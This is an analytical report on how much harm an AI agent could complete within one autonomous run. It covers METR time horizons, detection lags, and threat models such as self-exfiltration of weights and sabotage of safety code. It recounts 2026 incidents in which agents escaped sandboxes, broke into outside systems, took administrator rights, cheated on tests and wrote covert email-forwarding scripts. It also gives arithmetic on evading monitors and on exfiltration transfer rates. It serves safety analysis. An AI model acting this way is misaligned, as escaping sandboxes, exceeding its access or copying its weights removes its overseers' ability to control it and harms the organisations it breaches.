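# Catastrophic harms an AI agent could complete within a single autonomous run

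## What a single run is and when a harm counts as finished

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It acts, sees the result and acts again, without a person at each step. An agent can complete some harms in a single session. If it wipes a company's records in one afternoon, the damage is done even if no similar agent ever runs again. Arguments that agents could cause a catastrophe often involve a longer process, in which an agent holds on to a hidden goal for months, across many separate sessions, and waits for an opportunity. How bad a single-session harm could get depends on how long the session lasts, what the agent can reach during it, and what keeps going after it stops.

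### One assignment, from launch to stop

A model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training sets and ordinary use leaves unchanged. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. By itself, a model only takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a harness or scaffold, carries out the commands it writes. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport describes this as a cycle of ask, act and report. This cycle lets an agent read email, browse the web, write code and operate other software, so its errors can have consequences beyond one conversation, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026) points out.

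Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why her firm's nightly billing job keeps crashing, and to fix it. The harness gives the model the assignment and a description of the available tools. The model writes a command to open the billing code. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. After a few dozen rounds of reading logs, changing lines and running tests, the model reports that it has finished, and the harness stops. A colleague then reviews the change and merges it into the code the firm uses.

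That is one run, meaning a continuous execution of an agent on one assignment, from launch until it stops or someone stops it. The colleague's review comes after the run, but if a firm lets agents merge their own work, the merge is part of the run.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. During a run, the window holds the assignment, the commands, their output and any notes the model has made. Its size is limited, so on a long assignment the harness may have to remove older text and have the agent continue from a summary. This reset doesn't end the run, but the agent can lose information it had an hour earlier.

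A run also has an access level, which is what the agent is permitted or able to reach. The billing agent might work in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with a copy of the code and no internet access. It might have an employee's ordinary permissions, which cover the firm's code and internal chat. With administrator rights, it could change other people's accounts or shut down servers. At a company that develops AI, a further level is access to the models' stored weights. An agent can sometimes reach systems it has no permission to reach. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026) reported that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

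When the billing run ends, the agent loses its context window, along with its plan and its understanding of the problem, except for whatever the firm keeps in its logs. The sandbox normally disappears too, with any programs still running in it. An agent that the firm launches from the same weights the next morning knows nothing about the billing job unless someone tells it or it reads about the job in a file.

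Anything the run put somewhere else, such as a file on a shared drive, remains after the run ends. A process that the agent started on another machine keeps going until somebody stops it or the machine restarts. Credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, work until they expire or someone revokes them, and merged code runs every night. OpenAI's agents left a fair amount behind in 2026. *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that some had turned public wiki pages into message boards that later needed cleaning up, and the security firm CovertSwarm describes a shared software store that had accidentally become a memory for otherwise separate agents.

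Leftovers like that store can supply cross-run continuity, which is anything that lets a later run carry on an earlier run's project, such as a lasting goal, a memory or a shared file. It can be as simple as a text file. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* (2026) describes a British government test in which one agent noticed that another was using the same access and left it a text file with proposed rules for sharing. The arrangement held until one of them locked the other out.

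The single run matters because a model's aims may not persist from one run to the next. A language model acts from a character, or persona, and may act from different ones in different contexts. It is disputed whether a model's harmful aims belong to a persona that may not reappear in the next run. If they do, arguments that need a lasting goal weaken, because the persona may not return to carry out the later steps of the plan. This doesn't weaken arguments that need only one bad run, since the persona has to last only as long as that run. The aim can also be narrow. ITWeb's *AI breaks through to the other side* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of the July attack, which was that its models went to extreme lengths "to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". That attack took hundreds of agents, so it is a poor example of single-run harm, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't require an aim that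 outlasts the test.

### Finished, self-continuing and dependent harm

A harm is finished if the damage is done by the time the run ends. If the billing agent had administrator rights and deleted the customer database along with every backup, stopping it a minute later would not bring the data back, and neither would working out what it was trying to do.

A self-continuing harm goes on after the run ends, without further choices by the agent in that run. For example, an agent might merge a fix that overcharges every customer by a few cents, which the billing job then repeats each night. The size of the harm depends mostly on the detection lag, the time between the harmful act and when someone responsible recognises it. An overcharge that would be a nuisance if caught after one night could bankrupt the firm if it continued for five years.

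A dependent harm occurs only if other people or other runs later continue what the run started. For example, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents, after a context reset, had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them or sent an email (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*, 2026), so someone else would have had to use the scripts to cause the harm.

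A harm's category depends on how things stand when the run ends. The overcharging fix is a dependent harm while it waits for a colleague's approval, and becomes self-continuing once someone merges it. If the agent gets the approval during the run, nobody has to do anything afterward. This matters in practice because agents have tried to get approvals. Mint reports that during a safety test at a British government body, an Anthropic model tried to convince a human to approve what it was doing.

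"Completed in one run" is a strong claim only when the harm is finished or self-continuing. The damage then occurs even if everyone else does nothing, and defenders have to stop the run in time or find what it left behind. The phrase means very little for dependent harm, because nearly any disaster includes some work that one run could have done. The argument then depends on whether the people or runs that come next would cooperate and whether they would notice. If later runs of the same model have to take the next step, the argument requires cross-run continuity after all.

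A small, quick act can also cause damage much later. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control possibly hostile AI systems, argues in *Prioritizing threats for AI control* that when an AI can do something quite bad in a few actions, the developer should sometimes block suspicious actions until someone has reviewed them. A reader's comment beneath the essay gives the counterexample of an agent that produces training data that would make the next generation of models misaligned, meaning that they would have aims their developer never intended. Writing the data might take one run, but the developer has plenty of time to catch the problem before training on it, so this is a dependent harm until that training happens.

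### Two bars for a catastrophe

Losing a customer database is a disaster for one firm but falls well short of what people mean by an AI catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, provides one usable threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

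The Act defines "catastrophic risk", and the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is quite specific. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also have done at least one of the following:

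- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Several details of the definition's wording matter for single runs. An incident is not the same as a run, since hundreds of agents could contribute to one incident. Property includes intangible property, so a purely digital loss can count. The model's contribution must be material but need not be the only cause, so dependent harm can count too. Neither evading control nor theft of the weights meets the definition unless the deaths, injuries or losses follow. Unauthorised copying of the weights is a "critical safety incident", which the Act requires developers to report, only if it results in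 death or bodily injury. A model that copied itself to a foreign server and did nothing more would not have caused a catastrophe by this standard, though its developer might still have to report it under another clause if the model had used deception to get around the developer's controls.

The higher bar is lasting loss of human control. An independent scientific panel of the United Nations, in its first report in September 2026, described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times. The higher bar includes the word "lasting" because that description has no minimum duration and so could cover brief incidents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, already applies the phrase to the July attack, in which agents also took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI began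 shutting those runs down on 19 July. A short episode like that is serious, but it isn't the kind of loss of control that Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, called an important case of existential risk.

Buck Shlegeris uses a similar threshold in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (Redwood Research, 2024). He applies "catastrophe" only to end results, such as an AI amassing power or starting a war, and explicitly excludes an AI merely escaping its data centre.

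A harm could far exceed the legal bar and still fall short of the higher one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that he put the potential damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. People might still regain control after a loss on that scale. Amodei's scenario is also a forecast about a swarm, and a single run might do far less. The damage from a botnet would continue by itself only if the hijacked machines acted automatically, without waiting for someone to give them orders.

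### Four pathways

Shlegeris sorts catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment, which he defines as a deployment of the model without the developer's safety measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's definition is narrower, since Shlegeris also counts cases where an employee skips the safety steps out of laziness. The narrower definition suits harms that an agent causes by itself.

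With a rogue deployment, the catastrophe happens in two steps. First, something goes wrong while the safety measures are still in place, and the rogue deployment starts. Then the rogue deployment causes the catastrophe. Without a rogue deployment, the safety measures run throughout but fail to detect or prevent the harm in time. For example, a model might slowly bias the intelligence analyses that a government relies on.

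Shlegeris separates the two steps because he thinks starting a rogue deployment is far easier than causing a catastrophe. He argues that a catastrophe takes either a few wildly superhuman actions or a very large number of ordinary ones, and that each ordinary action gives the developer a chance to catch the AI. If he is right, a single run could plausibly start a rogue deployment but would rarely go on to complete a catastrophe. His argument is about how hard such work usually is, has no measurements behind it, and concerns models that are not vastly more capable than people. He also allows for an exception. The most compelling case he has heard for a catastrophe in few actions is an AI that sabotages the alignment of its successors.

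Redwood Research's later essay similarly distinguishes concentrated failures, which take only a few actions and could happen in a single run, from failures that require an AI to behave badly many times. Breaches of a developer's internal security are mostly concentrated failures. Sabotage and harm to outsiders mostly require repeated bad behavior, except in the rare case where one output is so critical that spoiling it would be enough.

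*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue AI activity by what the agent does into four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape, and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to other people's systems, as human cybercriminals already do. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that breaking in and breaking out had happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

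The July agents broke out but fell well short of full escape. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* (2026) compares them with an academic definition of a self-sustaining agent, which earns revenue, holds the money under keys it possesses, buys its own computing power and replicates. The July agents took computing power that nobody had given them, but they earned and bought nothing, and somebody else paid for every machine they used.

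Four pathways to catastrophe follow from these classifications, and a single run could at least begin each of them.

- *Copying the weights out.* An agent sends its own weights to computers that its developer does not control, which is self-exfiltration. Anyone running the model there has what Shlegeris calls an external rogue deployment, and the closest of Sourbut's types is full escape.
- *Starting an unmonitored internal deployment.* The agent launches further copies of the model inside the developer's own data centre, outside the monitoring. This is Shlegeris's internal variety, and insider infiltration is the nearest label on Sourbut's list.
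- *Sabotaging safety-relevant code*, the software that trains, tests, monitors, logs or restricts AI systems. It needs no rogue deployment. Transformer notes that a capable enough model could sabotage the code behind researchers' experiments without doing anything particularly dramatic, and that Anthropic's own model, Claude, already writes over 80% of the company's internal code.
- *Attacking outside computer systems.* This is Sourbut's breaking in. An agent confined to a sandbox has to break out first, as OpenAI's did in July, while one with an open internet connection can start straight away.

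## How long agents run, what access they hold and how soon they are stopped

An agent can complete a harmful act in a single run only if it does so before the run ends. A run can end because the agent finishes its assignment, because it uses up its allowance of time or computing, or because somebody stops it. Most of the evidence on how much an agent can do before then dates from 2026. Much of it comes from tests with some safeguards switched off, which limits how far it applies to agents in ordinary use.

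### Clock time, human time and actions

The simplest measure of a run's length is wall-clock time, the time between launch and stop. Evaluators more often use skilled-human time, the time an expert would need for the same work, because it shows how hard the work is. Counting actions also helps, because each one is a chance for the agent to make a mistake and for someone to notice.

These measures can differ a lot for the same run. The billing agent might need forty minutes and sixty commands for a fix that would take an engineer new to the firm four hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, partly because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go. METR gives no exact ratio because it varies with the setup and the company running the model. An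 agent four times as fast as an expert could do sixteen hours of expert work in four hours, so it could start after the office closes and finish before anyone is back.

A run can last several days without involving very hard work. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. Wiping a thousand servers is closer to the maths problems, so an agent that can reliably wipe one server could carry on for days without doing anything difficult.

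The number of actions matters mostly because each harmful one is another chance for the agent to be detected. If a monitor has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flagging each harmful action, an agent that needs 30 of them would avoid being flagged 97% of the time. An agent that takes one every 30 seconds for a full day, or 2,880 in total, would avoid it about 6% of the time. The chances aren't really independent, because a monitor that misses one harmful action will probably miss similar ones, so the true figure for the day-long run is likely higher than 6%. Even so, this arithmetic supports Shlegeris's view that a catastrophe needing very many ordinary actions is hard to carry out.

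### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure based on how long tasks take skilled people. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate task lengths, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

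The curve is logistic, meaning that it is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. It has the form

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(H/t)))

where P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and P is one half. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success shrink by the same factor, exp(−β).

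Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, makes a convenient example. METR added an early version of it to the chart on 8 May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Treat the 16 hours as exact for the moment. At the 80% horizon P is 0.8, and this requires β · log₂(16/3.1) to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Since log₂(16/3.1) is about 2.37, β comes to about 0.59. The rest of the curve follows:

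| Time an expert needs | Chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 45% |
| 32 hours | 36% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 13% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. On this curve, the model still completes more than a third of 32-hour tasks, so a 16-hour horizon is not a limit on what it can do in one run. But an agent that gets only one try, because a failed attempt would expose it, might need much better odds than 50%. In that case, the 3.1-hour figure is a better guide to what it could do than the 16-hour one.

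The 45% chance is an average across 20-hour tasks, so the chance on any one task could be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If harmful tasks are like this, some 20-hour attacks would work nearly every time and others would fail however often someone launched the agent, and a defender couldn't use the average to tell which kind they were facing.

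### Reasons to distrust the exact numbers

The Mythos Preview example is only an illustration, because 16 hours is a lower bound and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its task set. When METR (2026) introduced the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those, and the rest were estimates.

This produces very wide margins of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally either.

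Even these margins may be too narrow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exactly known, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the worked example, that would put the chance of success on a 20-hour task anywhere from 29% to 63%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, and ErnestScribbler asks METR for data to test one remaining source of bias.

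When METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. The model may be worse at the intended task than its score suggests, which would lower an estimate of the harm it could do, but it may also be good at getting hold of things it isn't supposed to reach, which would raise the estimate.

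METR has published an update since the May chart, dated 20 November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. The models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of them useful.

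On the original chart, the horizon of the best models doubled about every four months. If that had continued from May to November, a 16-hour horizon would have grown to about 45 hours. There is a reasonable case that this extrapolation exaggerates what agents can do outside a benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real research than the chart implies, and that the gap is growing.

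OpenAI's figures look much lower than the Mythos Preview curve would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the unaided success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The curve would predict about 80% on a three-hour task and 70% on a six-hour one. The models and the work differ, so this isn't a proper test of the curve, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

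The more relevant figure for a harmful run depends on the kind of work involved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as finding security vulnerabilities. It found them significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An agent can usually tell whether it has gained access to a server, but it gets no similar feedback on whether anyone has noticed. The benchmark therefore probably gives a fair estimate of an agent's ability to carry out the technical part of an attack but overestimates its ability to stay hidden.

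### Runs that have lasted hours or days

Developers have reported long autonomous runs. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim from late 2025 that its model Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a chat application similar to Slack. That figure is the agent's running time. An expert might have needed much longer or less time, so it can't be used directly as t in the formula.

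OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives a more detailed account. It concerns an internal model that OpenAI built to work for very long periods and had credited two months earlier with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI describes such models as acting on their own over "hours, days, or even weeks". Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

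In one internal test, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to make a public submission on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission.

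OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it and used the idea in their own entries, several of which set new records. Nobody was hurt, and the contest arguably benefited. But OpenAI could not take back what the run had published, and a quick response would also be too late if a run published a dangerous secret.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It had found that its models remembered their instructions less well as runs grew longer, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that assesses the run as a whole, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

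OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the post. These results are encouraging, but a few weeks of limited use is little evidence about rare events, and OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards.

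Longer runs also seem to make misbehaviour more likely. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 found that the longer an agent was allowed to work on a test problem, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the agents' unauthorised message board. One reason is that some problems may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time will exhaust the permitted approaches and still have time to try unpermitted ones.

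### The access agents hold

Agents inside AI companies already have broad access because their work requires it. OpenAI's breakdown of research tasks gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. For tasks like these, an agent needs roughly the same access as an engineer would. For example, it can't launch a training run without permission to use the training computers.

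Two of the minor incidents from OpenAI's long-horizon model illustrate this. In one, the model found that a resource had disappeared and, with no good reason, began connecting to other machines assigned to the employee it was working for. It could reach what that employee could reach, but its attempts to connect to other employees' machines failed. In the other, after its commands had frozen, the model issued an instruction that would have shut down every process it had permission to shut down on that machine, but the instruction timed out.

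People can't closely watch all the work agents do, so most of the supervision has to come from software. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A person could probably read only a sample of that much work.

The best outside assessment of that software is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored agents. METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones. It also found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could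 fail if someone tried to disable or fool it.

METR tested the monitors at Anthropic by having one of its researchers play a hostile model for several weeks. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR notes that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still do their hard thinking in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would have great difficulty evading them. This protection would weaken if future models could plan without writing the plan down.

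METR's published study is more likely to overstate the quality of supervision than to understate it. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

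An agent can also gain access during a run that it didn't have at the start. The agents in the July attack began in isolated containers with no direct internet connection, though they could reach an internal store of software packages. By the time OpenAI stopped them, some had obtained administrator rights over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's. A sandbox therefore limits a run only if the agent can't escape in the time available, and OpenAI's long-horizon model needed about an hour to escape its sandbox.

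### Detection and response dates

The table uses dates from the 2026 incidents to show how quickly people noticed. "Recognised" means that someone responsible understood that agents had done something harmful, which can happen well after the first alert. The first four rows follow OpenAI's technical report. The last combines Anthropic's July disclosure with the starting month that Anadolu Agency gives in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

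| What agents did | When | First noticed | Recognised | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet through OpenAI's software store | By 26 May | About 26 May, by an internal team | After 6 July, by the leaders responsible | Route closed 5–6 July; agents found another from 8 July |
| Took administrator rights over the store | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | Store taken offline 5 July |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July, by OpenAI | Test blocked 20 July; models shut down 23–29 July |
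| Took administrator rights over an OpenAI computing cluster | 19 July | 19 July | 19–20 July | Removal of accounts and processes began in the first hours of 20 July |
| Broke into three organisations during tests of Anthropic's models | From April | Not before April | By 30 July | Disclosed 30 July |

The takeover of the software store went undetected for nine days, and the Hugging Face break-in for seven days counted from its end or nine from its start. Anthropic's earliest case may have gone undetected for more than three months, but that figure is an upper limit based on the date of disclosure. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, which also covers tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that detection took at least several days across the summer's incidents, and sometimes weeks or months. The cluster takeover of 19 July was detected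 faster, but the agents had rebuilt their access that day from keys left behind by earlier runs, so part of the problem was already six days old.

Early alerts did not always lead staff to stop a run. On 27 June, one day after agents took over the software store, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued for another eight days.

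The intrusion ended by accident. The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, and people investigating the failure the next day found the intruders' administrator account. An agent that used the store less might have kept its access for longer. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

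Chance also played some part in the Hugging Face case. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack, on 19 July, was about the separate takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. Nobody connected the two until OpenAI's responders came across Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies compared notes. Hugging Face had by then found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation, so it would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually, but that would have taken longer.

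Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, reported that it had shut down the family of models involved by 23 July, and halted all training and use of the main model on 25 July. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after it had recognised what was happening. The attack on Hugging Face did not necessarily continue for those nine days, but the sequence shows that "stopped" can mean several things and that a company may need time to find every copy of a model it is running.

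### What fits before the response

A run can complete a finished harm if

T < D + R

where T is the time from the first harmful act to the completed damage, D is the detection lag, and R is the time people then need to stop the agent. On 27 June, D for a first alert was about a day, but since nobody acted on it, the agents got nine. T doesn't include preparation that looks like ordinary work, because that gives nobody a reason to intervene. An agent could spend ten hours learning its way around a system it has permission to use and one hour doing damage, and only the one hour would count.

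The condition is easier to meet when the harm continues on its own, because the agent only has to put the harmful process or code in place before being stopped.

The summer's lags were long relative to how quickly the agents worked. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, while the lag was at least seven days. Many agents did this work, and one alone would probably have been slower, but the lag was more than 12 times as long as they took.

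An agent that runs for a week may still fail at a task that fits into that time. If it works four times as fast as an expert, it can attempt a task that takes an expert four hours in one hour, and the Mythos Preview curve gives it a 76% chance of success. In a full day it can attempt a 96-hour task, with a chance of about 18%, and in nine days an 864-hour task, with a chance of about 3%. The fourfold speed is an assumption, and the last two figures extend the curve far past the point where METR trusts it, but the pattern is probably right. If the response takes days rather than an hour or two, the main limit on hard tasks is the agent's ability rather than the time it has.

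If so, cutting the lag from nine days to one would rule out few difficult attacks, since agents would mostly have failed at the longer ones anyway. Cutting it from a day to an hour would rule out many more. When an agent repeats an easy task many times, though, every hour matters about equally. An agent wiping servers at a steady rate does nine times as much damage in nine days as in one. More capable models would also make more use of the extra days, because they have longer horizons.

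All of these lags come from tests, and OpenAI argues that its ordinary products would have done better. The agents in the July tests ran without OpenAI's usual filters on dangerous cyber activity, the instructions it gives its products, or auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions beforehand. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI used the setup and instructions of Codex, its coding product. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

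The auto-review result is more relevant to timing than the lower tendency to attack, which doesn't show how soon anyone would notice an agent that attacked anyway. A check that runs before an action can block it, so there is no lag if the check works. But OpenAI ran these experiments on an attack it already understood, which is easier to catch than a new one.

Another reason to expect faster recognition outside tests is that the staff on call on 27 June were looking at a hacking test, where agents are supposed to hack. The same scanning by an agent assigned to fix a billing system would have no innocent explanation, so someone would be more likely to stop it. OpenAI has also been tightening its monitoring and incident response since July, so the summer's dates may no longer reflect how quickly it responds.

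Other differences would probably make detection slower. Agents in ordinary use often have internet access from the start, so they don't need to escape a sandbox, which could set off an alarm. Transformer points out that some customers, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, can use models without the usual cyber restrictions. A company that uses an agent may have a much smaller security team than OpenAI, and may have nobody looking for this kind of problem. When an agent has been asked to change code, its changes look like normal work.

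The table is also a biased sample because it includes only incidents that somebody has noticed. The longer attacks take to detect, the more of them will be missing. The typical delay could therefore be longer than the published dates suggest, even if every company has reported honestly.

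## Copying the model's own weights out of the developer's systems

Self-exfiltration may be dangerous mainly because nobody can undo it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in 2023 that it is a key dangerous capability. His rule of thumb is that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's own servers. If it runs on somebody else's, the developer can ask their owner to stop it, but the owner may refuse or never reply. The developer would also need to find every backup, which is far harder than making another copy.

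Leike also thinks a developer doesn't need to know whether a model would exfiltrate itself until the model is able to. From then on, the developer has to trust the model's aims and hope that nobody inside or outside the company instructs it to do so.

To escape completely, a model has to reach its stored weights, copy them out of the developer's network, put them on hardware that can run them, and start them running. A single autonomous run could in principle complete all four stages, but each needs different access and tends to fail for different reasons.

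### Reaching the stored weights

A developer usually splits an agent's work between machines. One holds the weights and computes the model's next words, another runs the harness, and a third carries out the commands. If the billing agent took complete control of the machine that carries out its commands, it would still find no weights there. More generally, Hintze (2026) writes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model normally cannot read its own weights. The administrator rights that OpenAI's agents obtained in July 2026 therefore didn't necessarily give them access to their own weights.

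Reading the weights requires a permission that few employees need. At Anthropic, which tightened its security when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, two people must authorise access to the weights. An agent that had taken over one employee's account would still need another person's approval, so most attempts by ordinary agents would probably fail at this step. The barrier may be lower for agents that train models or write the code that runs them, because their work can involve handling weights. OpenAI already uses agents for both kinds of work.

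The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) is a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to replicate by itself. In one, an agent must copy model weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength. The models tested in 2025 struggled with the more realistic defences, but developers have since built more capable ones.

A model that can't reach its weights file might try to build a successor instead. Hintze tested this with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by training a new model on its output. Training one copy took billions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and days of computing time, and the copy acquired only part of the original's knowledge. He considers this method technically and economically infeasible for large models at present, so a faithful copy of a frontier model still has to come from the stored file.

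### Moving a very large file

The time needed to send the weights out is given by

time = size ÷ rate

If each parameter (an individual number in a model's weights) takes up one byte, a model with one trillion parameters is a file of 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit, or a billion bits, per second transfers that file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table compares this with a smaller file of 119 gigabytes (GB), roughly the size of the open model Qwen3.5-122B. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents copied that model between machines.

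| Rate of outgoing data | Time for 119 GB | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 26 hours | 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 11 days | 93 days |

Whether an agent could copy its weights in one run depends largely on the transfer rate. At 1 Gbit/s, it could transfer 1 TB in a little over two hours. At 1 Mbit/s, the same transfer would take about three months, which is longer than the runs OpenAI has described. A later run would then have to take over the copying, which would require continuity between runs.

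The agent could also leave a copying process running when it stops. The transfer then has to finish before people notice it and stop it, so, with D as the detection lag and R as the time they need to respond, the file stays inside as long as

rate < size ÷ (D + R)

If the developer takes nine days to notice and stop the transfer, it has to keep outgoing data below about 10 Mbit/s to prevent a 1 TB file from leaving. If it takes one day, the limit can be about 93 Mbit/s. For the 119 GB file and a nine-day response, the limit is 1.2 Mbit/s, so smaller models are harder to protect this way.

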